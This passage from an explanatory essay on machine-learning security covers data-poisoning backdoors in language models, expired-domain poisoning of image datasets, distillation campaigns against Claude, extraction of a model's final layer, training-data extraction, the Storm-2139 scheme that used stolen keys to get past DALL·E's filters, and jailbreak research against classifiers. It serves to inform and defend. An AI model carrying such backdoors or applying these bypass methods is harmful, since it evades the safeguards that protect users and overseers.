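Writing nonsense is a fairly harmless failure, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or to bypass safety training. In fine-tuning experiments that partly fill this gap, the researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew a hundredfold. But the attacker has to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which developers choose more carefully than web text. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply this data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, though researchers have studied this route less.

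A backdoor from pretraining also has to survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The team ran a small test by training backdoored models on German questions with English answers. 100 such examples cut the attack's success to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero for Pythia. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can only hope that general safety training happens to remove it.

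Other experiments had mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. In 2024 one team planted backdoors in a Claude model through fine-tuning and found that they survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. Another team poisoned pretraining data and found that nonsense backdoors survived but most jailbreak backdoors did not. I therefore expect some backdoors from pretraining to reach a finished product, but the 250-document experiment didn't show this.

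### Buying a place in the training set

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a developer's training set, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could simply make the page longer. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed a cheap way to guarantee inclusion in image datasets.

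LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Users download the pictures themselves. Some of the addresses are on domains whose owners have since stopped paying for them. An attacker can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's picture with the original caption. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

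Even a new dataset can have this weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released in August 2022, an attacker could have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether anyone still downloaded these lists by buying six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logging the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only a "not found" error. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended in 60% of cases, and made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent in more than 90%.

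Published hashes counter the domain trick. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. The dataset's maintainer computes a hash of each picture when collecting it and publishes the hash with the picture's address. The user's software computes the hash again after downloading and discards any picture whose hash doesn't match.

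The check also discards pictures that a website has merely resized or compressed. By August 2022 about 183 million images in LAION-400M differed noticeably from the originals, so a strict check would have discarded over 40% of the dataset, though Carlini and colleagues found no malicious images among the domains they sampled. Hashes also help only if people use them. Two older face datasets published hashes, but almost none of the download tools checked them. Six of the ten datasets adopted the recommended checks after the researchers' warning, but three large datasets released later had no hashes.

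A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since collection, so it will still match if an attacker wrote the page before the collector arrived. Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which many developers train on, have a related weakness. An attacker can work out to the minute when a snapshot will copy a given article, and an edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough to include moderators' corrections.

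### Documented attacks

Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down within 24 hours because users had taught it to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that their other messages would get through. On VirusTotal, someone submitted many slightly different samples from one ransomware family, which caused that family to be misclassified.

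Tay, the Gmail filter and the VirusTotal service all kept learning from new input after release, so the attackers needed no access to the original training data. The insurance company's phishing filter is exposed in the same way. The March 2025 NIST list includes no backdoor in the pretraining data of a commercial language model.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison LAION-400M or a smaller dataset, CC3M, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The one match belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. This is good evidence that nobody had attacked these two datasets this way up to 2022, but we can infer little from it about poisoned text. Victims also have no reason to report a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

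### Filtering, trigger detection and inspection

A developer can try to remove poisoned documents before training. Those in the 250-document experiment would probably be easy to spot, since each contained hundreds of random tokens. Because 100 documents had failed where 250 succeeded, a filter that caught 60% of them might have been enough. But the attacker can write more documents. Getting 250 past a filter that catches 60% takes 625, and getting 250 past one that catches 99% takes 25,000. The attacker could also use fluent text, such as a passage that switches into correct German, which would be much harder to tell from ordinary web pages.

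Research on smaller models suggests the same. Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Two established methods look for poisoned examples that stand out in the model's internal representation of the data. Both failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors.

Trigger reconstruction searches the finished model for a small pattern that reliably pushes many inputs towards the same wrong answer, and treats such a pattern as a likely trigger. This has worked on image classifiers when the trigger is a fixed patch. It works less well when the trigger changes with the input or is a meaning or style. Language models are also harder to search because they have far more possible triggers and outputs.

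Other methods inspect the model's internals. One trains a second model to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, but it needs thousands of example networks to learn from, which is infeasible for large language models. Vassilev and colleagues also mention proposals to search language models for the internal features that respond to a trigger. Detection also has a theoretical limit, because without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a pattern that occurs naturally in the data.

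Further training on clean data is easier to apply. Souly and colleagues found that at least 1,700 more training steps weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In Llama, where they had put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success close to zero. A developer therefore can't assume that a fixed amount of extra training will remove every backdoor.

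Some defences can guarantee that a given number of poisoned examples won't change a classifier's answer. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. Each poisoned example falls into only one part, so 250 of them can change at most 250 votes. A vote that switches from the leading answer to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so the result is safe if the lead is more than 500. That requires more than 500 separately trained models, which might be affordable for a phishing filter but not for a large language model.

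The insurance company can do little about the text someone else used to train its assistant. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted part of the system and limiting the harm its output can do. For example, if the assistant can look up only the customer whose claim is open, a hidden trigger can't make it output the whole database.

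## Copying a model through its public interface

A company that sells access to a model has to let strangers query it, and every answer reveals a little about how the model works. In model extraction, an attacker collects enough of these answers to recover parameters or build a model that behaves like the original.

An attacker can easily recover the parameters of a very simple model from its outputs. The insurance company's phishing filter computes 1.5L + 2U + P − 5. If it returned this score to senders, an empty message from a known sender would get −5. Adding one link would give −3.5, so the weight of a link is 1.5, and two more messages would reveal the other weights. Nobody has published a way to recover all the parameters of a large language model from its outputs.

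Competitors usually imitate a model's behaviour through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper in which the student learned to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Public interfaces rarely reveal that distribution, so today's students mostly learn to predict the teacher's text. A copied model can also help an attacker prepare evasion attacks.

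### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and by its account the companies went through proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over so many accounts that banning one makes little difference. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

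Some requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model more to imitate than the answer alone. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning to make a model more likely to produce highly graded answers. MiniMax, which accounted for most of the traffic, focused on coding and using software tools.

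A single request could look harmless, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The warning sign was that variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic identified the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Anthropic said the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

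Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies and much larger numbers. It gave no totals for MiniMax or SenseTime, the seventh company.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
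| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total |

These are counts of traffic, and a company may not have trained on all of it. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary assistant to help build its model-development software.

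### Replies and outside evidence

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It described the signals it used to identify those companies but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its attributions.

The three companies named in February did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (Babu). Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported a similar accusation in June. Silence is weak evidence either way, since a company might have legal reasons not to comment.

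A Moonshot employee replied in July, after the White House said that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5 to make its Kimi K3 model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases. That is a good objection to the idea that Fable produced most of K3's abilities, but a weaker one to the idea that Moonshot used Fable's answers late in training. It also doesn't address the February accusation, which concerned older versions of Claude.

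China's government has disputed the claims more broadly. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said that the US accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Its statement did not mention the fraudulent accounts. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported that in September the government again called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique.

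The September statement answered *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory accuses six companies, including the three that Anthropic named in February. This is support from outside Anthropic, but the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give for the distillation.

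The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed. This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but it can't show whether Moonshot collected that text through false accounts, bought it or found it on the public web.

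So it seems likely that at least some of these companies trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic is still the only source for the numbers of accounts and exchanges.

Sources differ on how much the companies gained from distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. But scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, which may differ from how much it helped. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from frontier models gives a student model a very good start in reasoning but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

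### Recovering part of a production model

A student model can imitate its teacher even if their parameters are quite different. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered some of the parameters of commercial language models using only their public interfaces.

The attack exploits the last step of the calculation. A language model first condenses the text it has read into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state h. It then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

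z = W h

The result z contains one score per token, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more, while d is often only a few thousand. The model therefore computes each list of scores from a much shorter list of numbers.

Suppose that a toy model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. The table shows its scores for four prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (2, −1) | Prompt D, h = (4, 3) |
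|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker sees only the scores, not W or h, but can work out from them that column C equals B minus A and column D equals A plus B. Any prompt the attacker adds will produce another column that is a combination of A and B. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns from which all the others can be built. Here it is 2, the width of the hidden state.

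With a real model, the attacker collects scores for more prompts than the hidden state could plausibly have dimensions, then computes the rank of the resulting matrix. Rounding errors make every column slightly irregular, so the researchers estimated the rank from singular values, which measure how much the data varies in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the d-th, where d is the number of dimensions in the hidden state.

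The same calculation recovers W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. If G is any invertible d × d matrix, then WG and G⁻¹h produce the same scores as W and h, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two pairs, however many answers they collect.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to any token. The researchers used the bias to push other tokens into that group and worked out their original scores a few at a time. For less than $20, they extracted the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found hidden states of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also determined the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden states but did not publish it, and estimated that extracting its full matrix would cost less than $2,000.

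The attack recovers only the model's last layer, which reveals a design detail that OpenAI had kept secret but is not enough to run the model. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces so that users could no longer combine a bias with log-probabilities in the way the attack required. The researchers also described slower versions that need no log-probabilities, so the change made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out in principle.

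### Finding out what a model was trained on

Other attackers use a model's answers to learn about its training data. In the simplest form of membership inference, the loss-threshold test, the attacker guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a chosen threshold.

Suppose that someone wants to know whether a particular letter helped train the insurance company's assistant, and sets the threshold at 1.0. To keep the arithmetic short, the letter has four tokens, to which the assistant gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The loss is the average of −log p:

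(0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.51) / 4 = 0.38

The test classifies the letter as part of the training data. A letter with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 has a loss of 1.51, so the test classifies it as not part of the training data.

A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict, like a standard reminder to renew a policy. A better test subtracts the loss of a second model that never saw the company's letters. Even then, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 candidate letters were in the training data, and the test catches 60% of them but also flags 5% of the rest, it flags 60 letters correctly and 495 wrongly.

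The membership test works best on models trained many times on the same examples. Large language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, and Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that membership tests on such models usually did little better than guessing.

Training-data extraction makes the model produce text it has memorised, so the attacker does not need a candidate text to test. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that an unusual kind of request made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and sometimes repeat passages from its training data. They confirmed the copies by searching for long exact matches in a large collection of web text. With about $200 of queries they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some of which contained people's contact details. A model can therefore have memorised private text even if it reveals none in ordinary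 conversation.

### Defences

Query limits do little against distillation through many accounts. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to two US senators, counted 28.8 million exchanges from almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 per account per day. At its peak, according to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A limit might have caught that, but Alibaba could have slowed down or added accounts.

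Account checks make each account harder to get. Anthropic now asks some customers it finds suspicious to verify their identity, and tries to trace whole networks to one organisation before it acts. But proxy services also use keys stolen from legitimate customers. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors. MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges of other people who used it, and an identity check would show that those people were real users.

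Restricting outputs worked fairly well against attacks that recovered the final matrix, because few customers needed the combination of features those attacks used. Distillation is harder to stop this way, since customers pay for the answers themselves. Developers can still withhold the reasoning that comes before an answer. Claude returns a reference to its hidden reasoning, which the interface can use to retrieve that reasoning later in the same conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by using saved references in new sessions. It has since begun summarizing the reasoning and restricting edits to earlier parts of a conversation.

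Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have reduced the amount of harvested data by 90% to 99%. The company tied reasoning data more closely to the account that produced it and added a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Anthropic probably also cannot count data taken by campaigns it has not detected.

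Safeguards against distillation also affect legitimate customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that applies to individual requests, it could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, and Clubic points out that these include legitimate ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, so a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

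Differential privacy protects the training data. It limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure. For every set S of possible resulting models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The guarantee also limits membership inference. If a test wrongly flags 5% of the letters not used in training, it can correctly flag at most 5% × e^ε, plus δ, of the letters that were. With ε = 1, that is about 14%, compared with 60% in the example above.

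The usual method caps how much each training example can influence each parameter update, then adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate. VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model that Google trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time, so it gives less protection to a fact that appears in many records.

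Differential privacy does not prevent distillation. A competitor can train a student model on the answers of a model trained with it as easily as on those of any other, and the final matrix is just as exposed to extraction.

### An attack or a breach of terms?

Unauthorised distillation is technically a form of model extraction, but calling it an attack is more controversial. Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026) argues that "distillation attacks" is a dangerous term because it lumps a standard training method with jailbreaking, false identities and breaches of contract. He thinks the confusion is encouraging laws that could hurt American companies that build on Chinese models.

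Experts whom Shen cites also reject the word "theft", arguing that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Critics see a double standard too. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, saying it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and Anthropic argues that this is fair use.

Just Security takes the opposite view and calls for the US government to respond to "adversarial distillation" with escalating legal measures. Supporters point to the secrecy and scale of the campaigns. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the White House's concern that they let foreign companies release apparently comparable models at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student model. That is a reason to worry about the student, but it would apply equally if the student's developer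 had paid for every answer under its own name.

Lambert's distinction seems right, though it doesn't excuse most of what Anthropic describes. Training on another model's answers, without deception, is at most a breach of the provider's terms. Using stolen cards and keys is fraud regardless of what the answers are for, and extracting reasoning that a system is designed to hide is an attack on confidentiality in the usual security sense. SenseTime's purchases are harder to classify because the vendors had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, and a buyer of such records doesn't need to send Claude any requests.

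## Defeating an image generator's safety filters

In July 2024 Microsoft discovered that outsiders were using credentials stolen from its customers to make forbidden pictures with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Like the proxy services that resell Claude, the group sold access to someone else's model, but its buyers wanted pictures the model's restrictions were supposed to prevent.

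Most of the public evidence comes from Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) and Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a statement about the same lawsuit. Both give only the plaintiff's side, so the details are allegations.

### How the group sold access

Microsoft rents OpenAI's models to approved customers through Azure, its cloud platform. A customer's software can identify itself by sending an API key, a string of 52 random letters and digits, with every request. If each position can hold any of 36 characters, there are about 10⁸¹ possible keys, far too many to guess. Keys can still be easy to steal, because programmers sometimes leave them in code they publish, and criminals run tools that search for them.

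Microsoft said in its public statement that the group had scraped exposed credentials from public sources, but said in its complaint that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. Undated slides that appear to be Microsoft's own give the number of compromised keys as 379.

The group's developers built two programs. One was a simple application in which a user described a picture and chose a few settings. The other ran on a relay server, which passed the request to Azure with a stolen key and returned the result. The user needed no programming skill. Other members ran versions of these tools and offered them at different levels of service and price, with detailed instructions for making forbidden content.

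The application also tried to stop Azure from rewriting users' descriptions, which Azure does partly for safety, and it reported when Azure had rejected one. Microsoft alleges that these features, combined with direct access to the service, let the group work out how to get around the filters. Azure adds a label to each picture's metadata identifying the service that made it, and the group's system could replace this label with its own.

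According to the complaint, the group produced thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft left the celebrities' names, the images and the prompts out of its filings to avoid spreading the material. The slides also list children among the people targeted with abusive images and record that Microsoft reported images and prompts to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they give no numbers. The customers whose keys the group stole lost money because each image used credit they had paid for.

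The size of the business is hard to judge. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described one relay with more than 3,500 users, but some of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members trying to blame each other. In the complaint, Microsoft claims damages for at least 2,500 acts of circumvention at $200 to $2,500 each, or $500,000 to $6.25 million for 2,500 acts. That number is a minimum for legal purposes, not a count of pictures.

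### The lawsuit and its outcome

Microsoft filed its original complaint on December 19, 2024, against ten people it could not yet name, as reported in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. A federal judge in Virginia allowed the company to seize a website the group depended on. The filings became public on January 10, 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*.

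Members of the group quickly began speculating in their chat channels about who the defendants were. They posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and some wrote to the lawyers to accuse other members. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names in case prosecutors wanted to investigate them. It said it was preparing criminal referrals in several countries.

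There is no sign of a judgment or an arrest. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions against cybercrime, mentioned only the seizure of domains in this case. Microsoft would probably have listed any arrests or sentences, since it did so for two other cases, with arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt.

Microsoft argues that the group's reaction shows the lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. The quarrels are good evidence that the lawsuit disrupted this group, but little evidence of its effect on anyone else. Microsoft says in the complaint that the defendants would probably resume if they got more keys. Schneier, in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, welcomed the lawsuit but was "not sure this will matter in the end". One reason for doubt is that people can also download image generators and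 run them on their own computers, where no company can close their account.

### The layers of protection

Developers use several layers of protection because they expect each to fail sometimes. The first layer is training, in which developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding similar answers. DALL·E produces pictures and doesn't converse, so OpenAI's nearest equivalent was to remove the most explicit pictures from the model's training data. OpenAI also used other techniques to prevent realistic pictures of real people's faces.

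The second layer is the operator's instructions, which for a chatbot are the system prompt. Azure's image service similarly rewrites every description before DALL·E receives it, for instance to avoid depicting a public figure.

Classifiers form the third layer. Azure runs one set on the user's request and another on the result. They sort content into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity, and the service blocks whatever exceeds the customer's settings.

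Microsoft's filings don't explain how its image classifiers work, but researchers have taken apart a simpler one. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download, came with a filter that Javier Rando and colleagues examined in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter turns each finished picture into a list of numbers v that represents its content, and compares v with 17 stored lists c, each representing a forbidden concept:

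similarity = v·c / (|v| |c|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The filter blocks the picture if the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. Rando and colleagues found that the concepts all concerned sexual content, so the filter let violent pictures through. Like a malware detector, such a filter can be evaded.

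Account controls are the last layer. Microsoft restricts who may use the service, stores requests and results for up to 30 days, and looks for customers whose requests repeatedly trigger the classifiers. Employees can review flagged material. Microsoft then warns the customer by email and may suspend the account.

| What Storm-2139 did | Layer affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used stolen keys | Account controls | Requests appeared to come from approved customers |
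| Sent requests from its own software | Operator's instructions | Rules built into the customers' own applications did not apply |
| Tried to stop Azure from rewriting descriptions | Operator's instructions | Microsoft does not say how often this worked |
| Recorded which descriptions Azure rejected | Input and output classifiers | Thousands of harmful images got through |
| Obtained sexual images of real people | Training | DALL·E could still produce what OpenAI had tried to prevent |

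The stolen keys got the group past the login and also undermined abuse monitoring, which treats the account holder as responsible for the requests. A warning email would have gone to the company whose key the group had stolen. Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024, but the group kept using stolen keys until at least September 17. According to the complaint, the misuse would have continued if Microsoft had not then replaced the keys.

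Reporting each rejection was also useful to the group, because users could keep trying. Suppose that the filters miss a forbidden request with probability q, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the filters stop 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user who learns from each rejection does better than this and one who repeats the same mistake does worse. The filters therefore protect well only if something also stops a user from continuing to try.

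### Why models trained to refuse still comply

A jailbreak of a language model has to overcome the model's safety training as well as any filters. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt named two reasons this training fails.

They called one of them competing objectives. Training teaches a language model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but an attacker can combine a harmful request with an innocent-looking instruction about the form of the answer that the model can't easily follow while refusing. The model's answer then depends on which tendency training made stronger in that situation. Developers can't strengthen refusal without limit, because the model would start refusing ordinary requests.

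The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to interpret a request in an unusual form without treating it as the kind it was trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues found that some attacks of this kind worked on GPT-4 but failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not interpret the disguised request well enough to answer it. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack unless its safety training expands along with its abilities.

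The team tested its attacks on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used in their own safety testing. For each request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. Those models are long out of date, so the success rate is weak evidence about current ones. The two causes still matter because developers continue to add refusals to models that have learned far more than any set of safety examples covers.

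The same mismatch can affect filters. According to the complaint, Microsoft trained and tested Azure's text filters in eight languages, though they can work in many others. If a model handles a language better than its filter does, the filter may miss requests that the model can answer. Microsoft does not allege that Storm-2139 exploited this.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence from a developer on how well classifiers can protect a language model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, January 2025) describes its system. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules stating which kinds of content are allowed or forbidden. A language model uses the rules to write many example requests and answers, which the developers translate, reword and disguise in the style of known jailbreaks. They use these examples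 to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

Because the examples come from written rules, Anthropic can forbid a new type of content by changing the rules and retraining. The disguised examples are meant to reduce mismatched generalization.

Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions on a list. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation for everyday use.

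The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by a language model. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, a difference too small to be statistically significant in the sample. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

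These results come from two different systems. Participants failed to break the impractical prototype, while the 4.4% came from automated attacks on the improved version. In February 2025, Anthropic let people attack an improved version in a week-long online demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers still have some use, since 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to break them, but the demonstration shows that a system nobody has broken in one trial may fail in the next.

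Anthropic described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). The earlier output classifier evaluated an answer without the question, so it could miss a harmful answer that seemed harmless on its own. The new classifier evaluates the two together. To save computation, Anthropic added a first check by a linear classifier, like the insurance company's phishing filter, which uses numbers the model has already calculated while processing the conversation. Only suspicious conversations go on to the classifier that needs more computation.

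The new system requires about 1% more computation and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests. In 1,700 hours of testing, participants found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic organised these tests and has an interest in good results, although it published the failures of the 2025 demonstration.

The classifiers target a narrow set of subjects, chiefly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary users ask for detailed help with those, so a strict filter causes little inconvenience. Image services have a harder problem, because a picture of a celebrity is usually harmless and a forbidden one may differ only in clothing or pose. We therefore can't infer from the low refusal rates how well the same method would protect an image generator.

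### How much effort a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that finding them was taking longer. They needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against requests related to biological weapons, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The effort varied greatly between companies and types of request, so less closely guarded content may still take very little time to obtain.

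Seven hours of expert work would discourage a casual user, but others need less effort if one person finds a method and sells it. Storm-2139 ran this kind of business. A few people did the technical work, and the buyers only typed descriptions.

Automation can also reduce the human effort. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026), by researchers at the UK institute, describes a program that finds universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers without human help. Gradient search needs access to a model's internals, but this program relies only on whether the classifier flagged each attempt. Storm-2139's software gave its users the same kind of information.

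The program sets off many flags before it succeeds, so its developers recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across requests as well as judging each one. This works if the company can connect the requests to one attacker, which means better content filters still depend on the security of customers' accounts. A group with 379 stolen keys could spread 10,000 flagged attempts over all of them, about 26 per key, mixed with each owner's legitimate traffic.

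### Misuse as an attacker's goal

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists three attacker goals for models that classify or predict: violating availability, integrity or privacy. These familiar computer security terms describe attacks on safety filters poorly. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means deliberately getting around the restrictions the owner has placed on a system's use.

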